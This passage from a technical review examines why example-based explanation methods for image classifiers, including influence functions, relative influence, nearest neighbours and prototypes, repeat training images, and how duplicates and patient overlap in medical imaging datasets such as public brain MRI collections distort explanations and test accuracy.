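Ordinary influence is the dot product of the test gradient and the vector $H^{-1} g$. Relative influence divides this by the length of $H^{-1} g$, which leaves the length of the test gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The test gradient is the same for every training image, so relative influence ranks training images by the cosine alone. Suppose the test gradient has length 1, image A has a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, and image B has a vector of length 40 and a cosine of 0.2. Image B ranks higher by ordinary influence (8 against 0.9), but image A ranks higher by relative influence (0.9 against 0.2).

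A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss instead of the shift in the parameters. It divides by the square root of the image's influence on itself, $\sqrt{I(z, z)}$. Garima and colleagues had used the TracIn equivalent of this self-influence to search for wrong labels, so the divisor tends to be large for odd images.

Barshan and colleagues then counted how many different training images appeared in the explanations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their network had only 24,234 parameters, so they could use all of them, and restricting the calculation to the last layer therefore cannot have caused the repetition they found. The ranges below cover the two versions of relative influence.

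| | Influence functions | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Different images on all top-1 lists | 2,279 | 8,264 to 8,336 |
| Different images on all top-5 lists | 4,869 | 26,381 to 26,550 |
| Coverage of the top-5 lists | 9.7% | about 53% |
| Mean probability the network gave the top-5 images | 0.51 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

A coverage of 53% is not far below what random lists would reach. Drawing five images at random from the 50,000 training images for each of 10,000 test cases would give about 31,600 different images, or 63% of the training set, because random draws also repeat. Relative influence gave about 84% as many different images as random drawing, and influence functions about 15%.

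Random lists also score well on this count, so a good score doesn't show that the images were relevant. A retraining test is better evidence. For 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the training image that each method ranked most helpful, retrained a simple model from the same random seed and measured the change. Removing the image chosen by influence functions raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, against about 0.0085 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The parameters shifted by 0.039 with influence functions but by only 0.004 with relative influence. Relative influence therefore kept about 80% of the effect on the test loss with about a tenth of the effect on the parameters. The margins of error on the test loss were wide. Influence functions also work well for simple models like this one, so the figures may be less favourable for a large network.

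### What relative influence can hide

Nematov and colleagues found that relative influence scored only 0.30 on a measure they call correctness, while influence functions scored 0.80. But with five examples per list, relative influence had a higher value for active domain (probably coverage), at 0.22 against 0.059. Its listed examples also resembled the test case more closely, with an average similarity of 0.76 against 0.52.

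Correctness tests whether a list can reveal something the network is known to have learned. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in the labels of text messages, for example that every French message is spam. They first checked that the network had learned each rule. It was right on 83% to 92% of the test messages to which a rule applied. Then they explained those test messages and calculated the share of listed training messages that also met the rule's condition, whether or not their labels followed the rule. Under the French rule, a list with four French messages out of five scores 0.8.

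The results table is headed "image classification", but the paper describes these rules only for text messages. The coverage figures probably come from photographs and the correctness figures from text, so no single task shows both the gain and the loss.

Nematov and colleagues attribute the low score to the loss. The network had difficulty fitting the messages that followed a planted rule, and especially the few that broke it, and relative influence ranks such examples lower. This is plausible, but the formula only removes the advantage of a long gradient, so an unusual message would still come first if its gradient pointed exactly the same way as the test gradient. The gradients of many ordinary messages may have pointed in nearly the same direction, so the French ones no longer stood out without their extra length.

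Suppose a glioma training set includes 15 tumours on the border between low and high grade, which pathologists graded inconsistently and the network fits badly. When a new borderline tumour arrives, the radiologist most needs to see those 15 images, because their conflicting labels show that the training data do not settle how to grade it. Relative influence might list clear-cut high-grade tumours instead and make the case look routine. Influence functions would probably list the borderline tumours, but might also list them for clear-cut cases, where these images explain very little.

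Repetition can be reduced without losing this much correctness. Nematov and colleagues also tested datamodels, which train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula for how each training example affects the output. With five examples per list, datamodels had an active domain of 0.10 and a correctness of 0.75. Their active domain was nearly twice that of influence functions and their correctness only slightly lower, but they require a great deal of training.

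Barshan and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the reader, and that someone checking a dataset for bad examples may want both lists.

### Lists that describe the class

Scores computed only from the last layer can repeat for another reason. The product of two last-layer gradients splits into two factors:

$$g' \cdot g = (e' \cdot e) \, \left( f(x') \cdot f(x) \right)$$

With two classes, and the predicted label used in place of the unknown true one, the error $e'$ points in the same direction for every test case with the same prediction. The first factor therefore ranks the training images identically for all of those cases, and only the similarity of the embeddings, $f(x') \cdot f(x)$, can make the rankings differ between patients. With more classes, the direction of the error can vary a little, depending on which other diagnoses the network assigns appreciable probability.

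Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images* that training a classifier pulls the embeddings of a class's images together around one point, which helps separate classes but makes it harder to find varied examples within one.

Suppose two high-grade gliomas have the embeddings $(10, 1)$ and $(10, 2)$. Training image A has the embedding $(9, 1)$ and, in a representer-point score, a weight of 0.40. Training image C has the embedding $(10, 2)$ and a weight of 0.01. A scores 36.4 for the first tumour and 36.8 for the second, while C scores 1.02 and 1.04. A ranks first for both tumours, even though C has the same embedding as the second.

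A list of this kind is a class-level explanation, which shows what the network associates with "high-grade" but little about the patient. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, saw a related pattern when they searched for the nearest neighbours of one photograph of a car in different layers of ResNet-18. Early layers returned images with the same blue and white colours. Middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. The deepest layers returned vehicles in general, and some of the lower-ranked ones looked nothing like the test image. They inspected only one photograph, by eye, but the result is consistent with what classifier training is supposed to do.

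Searching an earlier layer might therefore give more specific examples. Dong and colleagues tested how this would affect accuracy by predicting each label from a vote among the ten nearest neighbours. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, middle layers did better than the deepest ones. On the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, only two late layers matched the network's accuracy, and one layer just before them returned images from several wrong classes. A developer would have to repeat this test for each medical collection. Vasconcellos and colleagues instead changed the training so that each class kept several clusters. Their best accuracy on four medical image collections was 95.01%, with 43 whole images as examples.

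The last layer can still hold details about individual cases. Barshan and colleagues used only the last layer to explain a network that guessed the language of a surname. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", influence functions returned six Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, none of them similar to "Vasyukov". Relative influence, using the same layer, returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov". As with the last-layer variant of HD-Explain, how a method combines the information in that layer seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses only that layer.

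### Hubs among nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour search does not use the loss, but it can also return the same images for many different cases. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) named this effect hubness in *Hubs in Space*. For each point $x$ in a collection, they counted $N_k(x)$, the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$. Points with a far higher count are hubs, and points with a low or zero count are antihubs.

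They measured the imbalance with skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 random points spread evenly over a cube, with lists of five, the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. For points drawn from a normal distribution it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

The cause can be seen by writing out the distance between a training embedding $a$ and a test embedding $b$, with $\mu$ as the mean of all embeddings:

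$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert b - \mu \rVert^2 - 2\,(a - \mu) \cdot (b - \mu)$$

For one test case, the middle term is the same for every training image. The last term depends on whether the two images differ from the mean in the same way, which is what a viewer would want the search to measure. The first term does not depend on the test case, and it is small for any training image near the mean, which gives that image an advantage on every list.

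In three dimensions, a small advantage in distance rarely matters, because a test case usually has some training images right next to it. In hundreds of dimensions, no training image is close and all are nearly the same distance away, so a small advantage can decide their order. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "nuisance hubs" for hubs that arise only in this way, since they do not necessarily resemble their neighbours in a meaningful sense. Because the distances are so similar, a little noise in the image can also change which neighbours come first.

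Large counts occur in practice. In *A computational study on outliers in world music*, which used lists of 60 neighbours, 129 of 8,200 recordings each appeared on more than 1,000 lists, while 3,332 appeared on none. Those 129 recordings, under 2% of the collection, filled at least a quarter of the places on those lists. *NeighborRetr* (2025) describes a similar split in a system that finds photographs to match captions, where many photographs were hardly ever among the top 15. *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2018) lists retrieval and classification among the tasks that hubs have made less accurate.

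These examples are not medical images, and the effect may be weaker in a classifier's embedding. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real datasets and found a clear correlation (0.62) between the number of dimensions and the skewness, but the skewness was often lower than expected from random data because real data vary in fewer independent ways than they have entries. One set of handwritten digits had 216 numbers per digit but an estimated 8.5 independent dimensions, and a skewness of only 0.8. A set of breast samples, with 30 measurements of the cell nuclei in each, had about the same skewness. A 512-entry embedding in which each class has collapsed into a tight cluster may also have few independent dimensions. Anyone with the embeddings can check the skewness by counting $N_k$, which requires neither labels nor retraining.

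Hubs and globally influential images tend to have opposite properties. A hub lies near the middle of the data, and the network often fits it well. An unusual scan at the edge of the embedding space is rarely the nearest neighbour of another image, yet it may rank first on hundreds of influence lists. Switching from influence functions to nearest neighbours may therefore replace one set of repeated images with another.

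### Prototype networks reuse images by design

Prototype networks, which compare every new image with a small set of learned typical cases, are a difficult case for the definition of repetition. *SIC*, by Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, describes a network that keeps three training images per class and bases its prediction on how similar the new image is to each. For chest X-rays, it keeps six images across two classes: "opacity" (a sign of pneumonia) and "no opacity". The test set had 6,671 X-rays. If each explanation shows the three images for the predicted class, at most six different images fill 20,013 places, so coverage is at most 0.03%.

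Showing the same few images for every patient is the most extreme form of repetition across cases, but it accurately describes how a prototype network works, because the network compares every patient with those images. The similarity scores and highlighted regions change from case to case and contain the information about the individual patient. Coverage is therefore not a fair way to compare a prototype network with influence functions, whose lists are meant to be specific to the test case. It is more useful to check whether the fixed set itself contains duplicates.

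In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) compared three prototype networks trained on mammograms, whose prototypes are small patches of training images. One network, ProtoPNet, had learned several prototypes of the chest muscle at the edge of the image. For a public collection with detailed annotations, they also counted how many kinds of lesion the prototypes covered, defining each kind by features such as shape and margin. In one run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, 135 of the 400 prototypes were on lesions, and they covered only 33 kinds, an average of about four prototypes per kind. Averaged over three runs, the number of kinds per lesion prototype was 0.13 for ProtoPNet, 0.31 for BRAIxProtoPNet++ and 0.53 for PIP-Net, though PIP-Net scored high partly because it had few prototypes.

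These duplicate prototypes show the same kind of lesion, but may well show different women. BRAIxProtoPNet++ takes every prototype from a different training image, so none of its 135 lesion prototypes shared a file. Taking prototypes from different files evidently doesn't guarantee variety in what they show. The categories are also approximate, because each prototype was given the most common category among its ten closest training patches, and on average that category accounted for less than 40% of them.

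Training can produce exact duplicates in these networks. *IAIA-BL* (2021), a prototype network for the margins of breast masses, started with 15 prototypes, five for each type of margin. Its training rewarded prototypes for being close to images of their own type and far from images of other types, but did nothing to keep prototypes of the same type apart. At intervals, it moved each prototype to the nearest patch in a training image of its type, so two prototypes that had become close could end up on the same patch. The final model had 11 prototypes, apparently because four of the original 15 were duplicates.

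## Copies, altered copies and images of the same patient in medical datasets

Repetition can also start in the training set. A collection may contain the same scan under two file names, or a dozen slices of one tumour. Whether these count as repeats depends on how similar the definition requires two images to be. The table lists relationships between images from closest to loosest.

| Relationship | What differs between the two images |
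|---|---|
| Identical file | Nothing, except perhaps the file name |
| Re-encoded copy | Compression, size or file format |
| Augmented copy | A deliberate crop, rotation, flip or added noise |
| Neighbouring slice or tile | Position within the same brain or piece of tissue |
| Second photograph of one lesion | Angle, lighting or distance |
| Later scan of one patient | The date, and possibly the disease |
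| One person under two identifiers | The patient number, and possibly anything listed above |

Double identifiers are an error in the records, not a degree of likeness between images. They can cause software that groups images by patient number to miss any of the other relationships.

An augmented copy of a slice, such as a recompressed version, usually gives a radiologist no new evidence for a diagnosis. A neighbouring slice a few millimetres away might, for instance if it shows dead tissue in the middle of a tumour that looked solid before. Some augmentations do change medically relevant information. A crop can cut off the ragged edge that made a tumour look malignant, and a left-right flip moves the tumour to the other half of the brain, although it leaves the grade unchanged.

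Copies, altered copies and further images of the same patient do not increase the number of patients supporting a prediction. Three slices of one tumour usually share one biopsy, so if the pathologist misread it, all three labels are wrong. Later scans are the hardest case because a low-grade glioma can become high-grade over the years, and two scans of one person may correctly have different labels. These scans are two examples of the disease but come from one patient. Someone checking whether a test image is new to the network needs the strictest rule, which rules out any test image whose patient also appears in the training set.

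### How software finds copies

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns a file into a short fingerprint. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing one bit produces a different one. False matches are practically impossible, but the method misses a copy of a slice saved with different compression. Hashing the pixel values instead of the whole file ignores differences in the file's header.

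*Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a fingerprint of this kind on 100 brain scans. The researchers turned each scan to a standard orientation and hashed its brightness values. All 300 copies with unchanged values matched their originals, including copies with an edited header or a different stored orientation, but none of the 100 copies with a single altered value did.

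A perceptual hash shrinks the image and records its coarse pattern of light and dark, usually in 64 bits. Similar images get similar hashes, so software can count the bits that differ and treat a small number as a match. But at this scale, most brain slices are a bright oval on a black background, and most chest X-rays also look alike. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tested a common setting that allows five differing bits in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. On a collection of children's chest X-rays, it flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images, although comparing the files and the pixels found no copies.

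Pixel correlation is slower but more precise. Shrink both images to the same small size, with $d$ pixels each, and compute

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i^2}}$$

where $u_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the first image minus that image's average brightness, and $v_i$ is the same for the second image. Three pixels with brightness 10, 20 and 30 have a correlation of 1 with three pixels at 30, 50 and 70, because the only differences are brightness and contrast. The formula therefore tolerates the changes that happen when people resave images.

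Pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss rotated, flipped or cropped copies, because it compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. This matters less for copies that a developer makes during augmentation, since the developer can record which original each one came from.

The formula also needs a cutoff above which two images count as copies. For a typical test image in Vangala and colleagues' audit, the best match in the training set had a correlation of about 0.92 for brains and 0.90 for chests, because all brains look alike and so do all chests. Only the brain collection had a second cluster of matches close to 1. With a cutoff of 0.98 they found 460 test images with a copy in the training set, and with 0.995 they still found 432, so the count depended little on which of the two cutoffs they used.

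Embeddings can find pairs that differ too much for pixel comparison, such as two scans of one person taken years apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to give similar vectors to scans of the same person and different vectors to scans of different people. They tested it on scans from a long-running study of ageing. For 99.8% of the scans, every other scan of the same person ranked as more similar than any scan of someone else. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing images, achieved this for 79%.

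That test used people whose identity was already on record. In a search for unknown repeats, the same network flagged 9,802 pairs, of which a human reviewer accepted 5,123, rejected 4,458 and left 221 undecided. No similarity cutoff would have reproduced the reviewer's decisions, because one undecided pair had a similarity of 0.972 while an accepted pair had 0.956. A classifier's own embedding would probably be less reliable for finding repeats, because training places images of different patients with the same diagnosis closer together.

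Different methods can also give different results on the same collection. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) describes an audit of *BRISC 2025*, a public set of 6,000 brain MRI images. The audit first removed 104 training images that were identical, pixel for pixel, to a test image. Among the remaining images, a perceptual hash flagged 356 close neighbours, while the embedding of a general-purpose image network flagged five. The researchers kept them all, treating the matches as warnings. They could not check whether patients overlapped because the collection has no patient numbers.

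### The merged brain MRI collection

The most widely used public collection of brain tumour MRI images with four classes (glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour) is a merger of three older ones. One is on the website figshare, and the others have the names SARTAJ and Br35H. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, audited a release with 5,616 images in a Training folder and 1,600 in a Testing folder:

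1. A perceptual hash compared all pairs of images and found 8,922 that differed in at most six bits.
2. Pixel correlation confirmed 5,786 of these pairs, using a cutoff of 0.95 on thumbnails of 56 by 56 pixels.
3. Joining all confirmed pairs with an image in common gave 688 groups, the largest with 28 images.

If the correlation check was right, the hash alone would have been wrong about 35% of the pairs. Such mistakes do more damage when software joins pairs into groups, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group even if A and C look nothing alike. In an early attempt that relied on the hash alone, Asare got a single group of 1,500 images.

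Even the confirmed groups probably contain some neighbouring slices. A group of 28 images is unlikely to be one slice saved 28 times, but it could easily be a run of slices that each resemble the next.

Of the 5,786 confirmed pairs, 2,077 match a Training image with a test image, and 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%) have a near-duplicate in the Training folder. If a developer demonstrated an explanation tool on one of those 569, the most similar "earlier case" could well be the same scan. The other 3,709 pairs each lie within a single folder, presumably most of them in the much larger Training folder, where both images can appear in the same list of similar cases. Ten confirmed pairs have conflicting labels, so what looks like one slice has two different diagnoses.

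Vangala and colleagues audited the same collection using only correlation, with a stricter cutoff of 0.98. They also checked SARTAJ on its own and used the chest X-rays as a control.

| Collection | Test images | Identical file in the training set | Near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged brain MRI | 1,600 | 0 | 460 (28.8%) |
| SARTAJ brain MRI | 394 | 88 (22.3%) | 259 (65.7%) |
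| Children's chest X-rays | 624 | 0 | 0 |

Asare also found 288 groups of images with identical pixels. This is compatible with the count of zero identical files because, to find these groups, Asare hashed pixels instead of files and included copies within each folder.

Merging creates copies between collections too. Vangala and colleagues found 82.9% of SARTAJ's images in the merged collection, nearly all as identical files. Removing the overlap left only 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images. A researcher who trains on the merged collection and tests on SARTAJ, as if it came from a different hospital, is mostly testing on training images. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) reports a similar problem on a smaller scale, with 550 exact copies among the images of four combined brain MRI datasets.

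A dataset's description does not always reveal that it shares images with other datasets. *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026), a set of 5,941 images, is described as "leakage-free" and as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. Its makers removed near-duplicates and describe checking only that no image appeared in more than one of the dataset's own folders. Asare also found no repeats inside it, but 4,266 of its images (71.8%) were near-duplicates of images in the merged collection, which left 1,675 for an independent test.

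Merging datasets also ties the diagnosis to the source. Nearly all the no-tumour images come from Br35H, while the tumour images mostly come from elsewhere. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on file size, image dimensions and compression settings, without access to the picture. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 95.9%, compared with 96.5% for ResNet-18.

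The networks in Asare's experiments relied mainly on the brain. Blanking out the background lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while blanking out the brain left most of them little better than guessing. But contrast and sharpness inside the brain can also reveal an image's source. Asare could predict from the networks' embeddings whether a tumour image came from figshare or SARTAJ with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common source. Two images may therefore be neighbours in an embedding partly because they came from the same older dataset.

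### The 7,023 images in the HD-Explain experiment

Sarvmaili and colleagues tested HD-Explain on 7,023 brain MRI images in four classes. A release of the merged collection has the same number of images and the same four classes. Jyotismita Chaki posted a copy of this release in 2023 as *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*. The test very likely used the same images, though the matching numbers do not prove this.

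Asare's release has 193 more images. Vangala and colleagues report 7,023 images, but their two folders add up to 7,200, so their release was probably a later one too. Neither set of counts therefore applies exactly to the HD-Explain experiment. Both are consistent with the "Yes" under "Duplicated Samples" in its data summary, and they suggest that the pool of training images contained hundreds of groups of practically identical pictures.

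The "No" entry for CIFAR-10 is less certain than it looks. Vangala and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found copies of training images in the test set of CIFAR-100, a related dataset. Perhaps nobody checked CIFAR-10 for copies when preparing the HD-Explain paper. This slightly weakens the argument that repetition on CIFAR-10 can't come from copies, although a few copies could hardly explain coverage of 50% or less.

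### Thirteen slices per patient

The figshare part of the merged collection is easier to study because every slice has a patient number. This part, *brain tumor dataset* (Cheng, 2015), contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, an average of 13 per patient, and shows three kinds of tumour.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, looked for copies in this original release and found no two slices with identical pixels. They then screened all 4.69 million possible pairs with thumbnails and perceptual hashes, and compared the 33,432 most promising pairs at full resolution. The highest correlation between slices of two different patients was 0.932. Ordinary brain images routinely reach 0.9, so this is weak evidence of copying. Neighbouring slices of the same patient were often extremely similar.

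An audit for exact duplicates would find none in this dataset, but a top-3 list drawn from it could easily consist of three neighbouring slices of one tumour. The result also suggests that most of the identical images in the merged collection came from SARTAJ or Br35H, or were introduced during merging.

Researchers can also use the patient numbers to check whether the same patients appear in both the training and test images. Asare traced 305 test images in the merged collection back to figshare. They came from 146 patients, 141 of whom also had slices in the Training folder. Vangala and colleagues used a stricter match and traced 201 test images, 192 of which shared a patient with the training images. Each result covers only a minority of the 1,600 test images, because SARTAJ and Br35H have no patient numbers.

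Even 233 may be too high a count of patients, because some patient numbers differ only in the letters at the end. When Li and Oluwadare ignored those letters, the 233 patients became 209, and the merged records covered 811 slices, more than a quarter of the dataset. Cheng advised treating each number as a separate person, and the original hospital records were not available to check.

### Copies and test accuracy

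Copies and shared patients can cause leakage, where a network has trained on information about its test cases. Its test accuracy may then overstate its accuracy on new patients. The two audits of the merged collection differ on how much this matters.

Asare trained six networks, which reached accuracies of 94.5% to 95.6% on all 1,600 test images. Their accuracies were 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 images that had no near-duplicate in the Training folder and no patient known to be in it. Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks and removed the 460 test images with copies. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points on average, but changed very little for the networks above 90%.

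One difference is that 258 of the 827 images Asare excluded had no near-duplicate but shared a patient with the training images. That can't fully explain the different results, though. Asare's most accurate network, EfficientNetV2-M, made 71 errors on the full test set and about 67 on the 773 clean images, so it made at most four on the 569 images with near-duplicates. Removing only those 569 would have lowered its accuracy from 95.6% to between 93.1% and 93.5%, a drop of at least two points, whereas Vangala and colleagues found no drop.

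The choice of measure may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Suppose a network correctly classifies 98 of 100 easy images from one class and 82 of 100 hard images from another. Plain and balanced accuracy are both 90%. Removing 50 of the easy images, including one of the two errors, lowers plain accuracy to 131 out of 150, or 87.3%, but leaves balanced accuracy at 90%. The network has not changed, and the removed images were no easier than the rest of their class. Asare reported plain accuracy on the clean images, and 63 of EfficientNetV2-M's 71 errors were on gliomas. If most of the removed images belonged to the other three classes, some of the drop comes from the larger share of gliomas among the remaining images.

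Vangala and colleagues suggest several reasons why copies might not have helped their networks. The copied images may have been slightly harder than the others, since the weakest networks improved most when those images were removed. Training was short and used strong augmentation, which discourages memorising single images. Clues about each image's source may also make the task so easy that memorising adds nothing. They tried to measure how difficult the copied images were using two models that had not been trained on any of these collections, one biomedical and one general-purpose. The biomedical model did better on the copied images than on the rest and the general-purpose model did worse, so they drew no conclusion from the test.

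Removing test images after training is an indirect test, because the network has already learned from the copies. Li and Oluwadare instead retrained their networks to measure the effect of shared patients. They divided the 3,064 figshare slices into five parts twice, first keeping each patient within a single part and then letting a patient's slices fall into several. Both divisions had the same number of slices of each tumour type in each part. They trained four kinds of network on four parts at a time and tested them on the fifth. Letting a patient's slices fall into several parts raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For two of the networks, they repeated the comparison with new random divisions and training runs, and the gap remained.

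Having the same patients in the training and test sets also made the networks' probabilities look more reliable. For ResNet-50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.2 percentage points on new patients and 0.3 on patients it had trained on. A radiologist shown a probability of 0.94 for a new patient would have less reason to trust it than the 0.3-point gap suggests.

The evidence that the networks recognised individual patients is weaker. In a further experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and added either other slices of the test patients or the same number of slices of other patients with the same tumour type. ResNet-50 gained 5.9 points from the test patients' own slices in one part of the data but only 0.2 in another. Of the four comparisons at full exposure, only the 5.9-point gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.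 Slices of one patient also share a scanner and a tumour location, and the network could have used either.

Networks can exploit this kind of overlap when they have nothing else to learn from. Li, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which the diagnoses in a brain MRI dataset were assigned at random, so there was no disease to learn. Test accuracy was above 93% when slices from the same person could be in both the training and test sets. It fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when each person was in only one set.

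### One person under several identifiers

Keeping patients separate requires correct patient identifiers. Li and colleagues looked for errors in the identifiers of a repository that combined 21 datasets and held 95,129 brain scans under 40,218 identifiers. The scans were complete and three-dimensional, unlike the single slices in the tumour collections.

One person can end up with two identifiers in several ways, most of them harmless in themselves. A study may assign new numbers to protect privacy when it releases updated data. People may join more than one study, and researchers may pass data on to another project that numbers its participants differently. Problems arise when someone combines the resulting datasets and assumes that different numbers mean different people.

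A hash of the brightness values found 1,316 groups of identical scans, almost all of them pairs, and 56% of the groups spanned more than one dataset. The embedding search and human review described above then found 1,275 groups of identifiers that probably belonged to the same person. These involved 6.4% of all identifiers, and 82% of the groups crossed datasets. (Li and colleagues call these "near-duplicates", but they can be scans taken at different times instead of altered copies of one scan.)

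Genetic data provided an independent check. For 54 pairs of records in different datasets, DNA had already shown that both records belonged to the same person, and the audit had grouped the two records together in every case. With only 54 pairs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 93%. The check also doesn't measure how often the reviewer wrongly linked two different people.

The reviewer's standard has a large effect on these numbers. A team at the University of Pennsylvania ran the same software on 22,386 of its own scans, with a higher similarity cutoff and a deliberately cautious reviewer, who accepted 9% of the proposed pairs, compared with 52% in the main repository. Because the cutoffs and review standards differed, the two rates can't be used to compare the datasets themselves. The review took only a few hours in both places, so checking by eye is practical even for large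 collections.

When one patient has two identifiers, counting the patient numbers in an example-based explanation can overstate how many people it shows, just as counting files can. Two scans in the explanation may have different patient numbers and come from different studies, yet show the same person.

### Chest X-rays, skin photographs and tissue

Vangala and colleagues warn that their rates apply to the brain tumour collections they audited and not to public medical images in general. Their chest X-ray collection, for example, had no copies between its training and test sets, so contamination on the scale of the merged brain collection is not inevitable. But they checked the X-rays only for copied images, so they would have missed two X-rays of one child taken a week apart.

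Skin photographs and tissue images need different checks from brain slices. Two photographs of one mole can differ enough in angle, lighting and distance that comparing pixels in fixed positions fails to match them. Images of pathology slides are far too large for most networks, so developers cut them into small tiles. Two tiles that overlap by half share half their tissue, but the shared cells are in different positions in each tile, so the correlation between the tiles may be close to zero. A record of which lesion or slide each image came from identifies related images more reliably than any comparison of pixels.

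Without such a record, an outsider has to search the images, which requires access to them. The ovarian tissue collection in the HD-Explain experiment is private, so outsiders cannot check how many slides or patients its 20,000 images come from.

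## How copies fill the list of explanations or drop out of it

Copies of a training image can fill a top-k list or drop out of it, depending on how the explanation method scores images. A nearest-neighbour search ranks every copy of an image close to the test image near the top. Leave-one-out influence can rank the same copies near the bottom, because deleting one copy leaves the others in the training set and the prediction may change little.

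### Four copies of one image

Four of the five images are identical copies of image A, with the embedding $(1, 0)$. The fifth is image B, with the embedding $(0, 1)$. All five have the target value 1, which stands for "high-grade". The model is ridge regression, which predicts the number $w \cdot f$ from an embedding $f$ and chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} (1 - w \cdot f_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

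The second term penalizes large weights. Ridge regression is far simpler than a neural network, but it works much like a network's last layer, and retraining it takes one line of algebra.

The copies of A affect only the first weight, and B affects only the second. With $c$ copies of an image, the best weight minimises $c(1 - w)^2 + w^2$, so $w = c/(c+1)$. This gives a weight of 0.8 for A's direction and 0.5 for B's. For a test case with the embedding $(1, 0.5)$, the prediction is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. The copies of A together contribute 0.8 to this total, and B contributes 0.25.

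Each copy of A is 0.5 from the test case and B is 1.12 away, so a nearest-neighbour search fills a top-3 list with three copies of A.

For leave-one-out, delete images, retrain and record the change in the prediction (using the prediction instead of the test loss avoids the need for a label):

- Without one copy of A, the first weight is 3/4 and the prediction falls by 0.05.
- Without B, the second weight is 0 and the prediction falls by 0.25.
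- Without any copies of A, the first weight is 0 and the prediction falls by 0.8.

Leave-one-out ranks B first, with five times the score of each copy of A, even though A supplies about three quarters of the prediction. If the training set had contained only one copy of A, deleting it would have lowered the prediction by 0.5, and A would have ranked first. With two copies, deleting one lowers the prediction by only 0.17, so B already ranks first.

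B can fill only one place, so the top-3 list would still include two copies of A. But suppose the training set had two more single images, C and D, each with its own direction in the embedding and a contribution of 0.25. The list would then be B, C and D, with A missing even though it contributes more than those three combined.

The other scores follow from the model's errors, which are 0.2 on each copy of A and 0.5 on B. The table leaves out step sizes and constant factors for TracIn.

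| Score | Each copy of A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (smaller is closer) | 0.50 | 1.12 | A |
| Leave-one-out | 0.05 | 0.25 | B |
| Influence function | 0.04 | 0.125 | B |
| Representer points | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| TracIn, after training | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| TracIn, before training (weights at zero) | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Relative influence | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |

TracIn's ranking changes during training. At the start, the model's error is 1 on every image, so A scores higher than B because it is more similar to the test case. By the end, B scores higher because the model has trained on four copies of A and fits it better. Adding the scores from the two checkpoints with equal step sizes gives 1.2 for A and 0.75 for B, so the copies of A fill the top of the list if the developer saved both checkpoints, but B comes first if the developer saved only the last.

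Relative influence ranks the copies of A first because it removes the effect of gradient length, and only their short gradients had kept them low in the list. A method designed to reduce how often the same images appear across cases can therefore put several near-duplicates in one list. It is unclear whether this happens often in practice, since Barshan and colleagues counted how many different images appeared across all the lists, not how many near-duplicates appeared together.

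### Masking

The copies of A mask each other's influence. The first copy added to the training set raises the prediction by 0.5, the second by 0.167, the third by 0.083 and the fourth by 0.05. Leave-one-out gives every copy the last of these amounts, because it deletes each one while the other three are still there. Deleting $s$ of the four copies lowers the prediction by

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{0.2\,s}{5 - s}$$

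which is 0.05, 0.13, 0.3 and 0.8 for one to four copies. The top of the fraction grows in proportion to the number of deleted copies, while the bottom shrinks. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) derives a ratio of the same kind for a regression coefficient. Its top and bottom each add up over the deleted observations, but the ratio does not, so observations with little influence on their own can have a great deal when deleted together.

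Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact relation for identical copies in linear regression. Removing all $c$ copies has

$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

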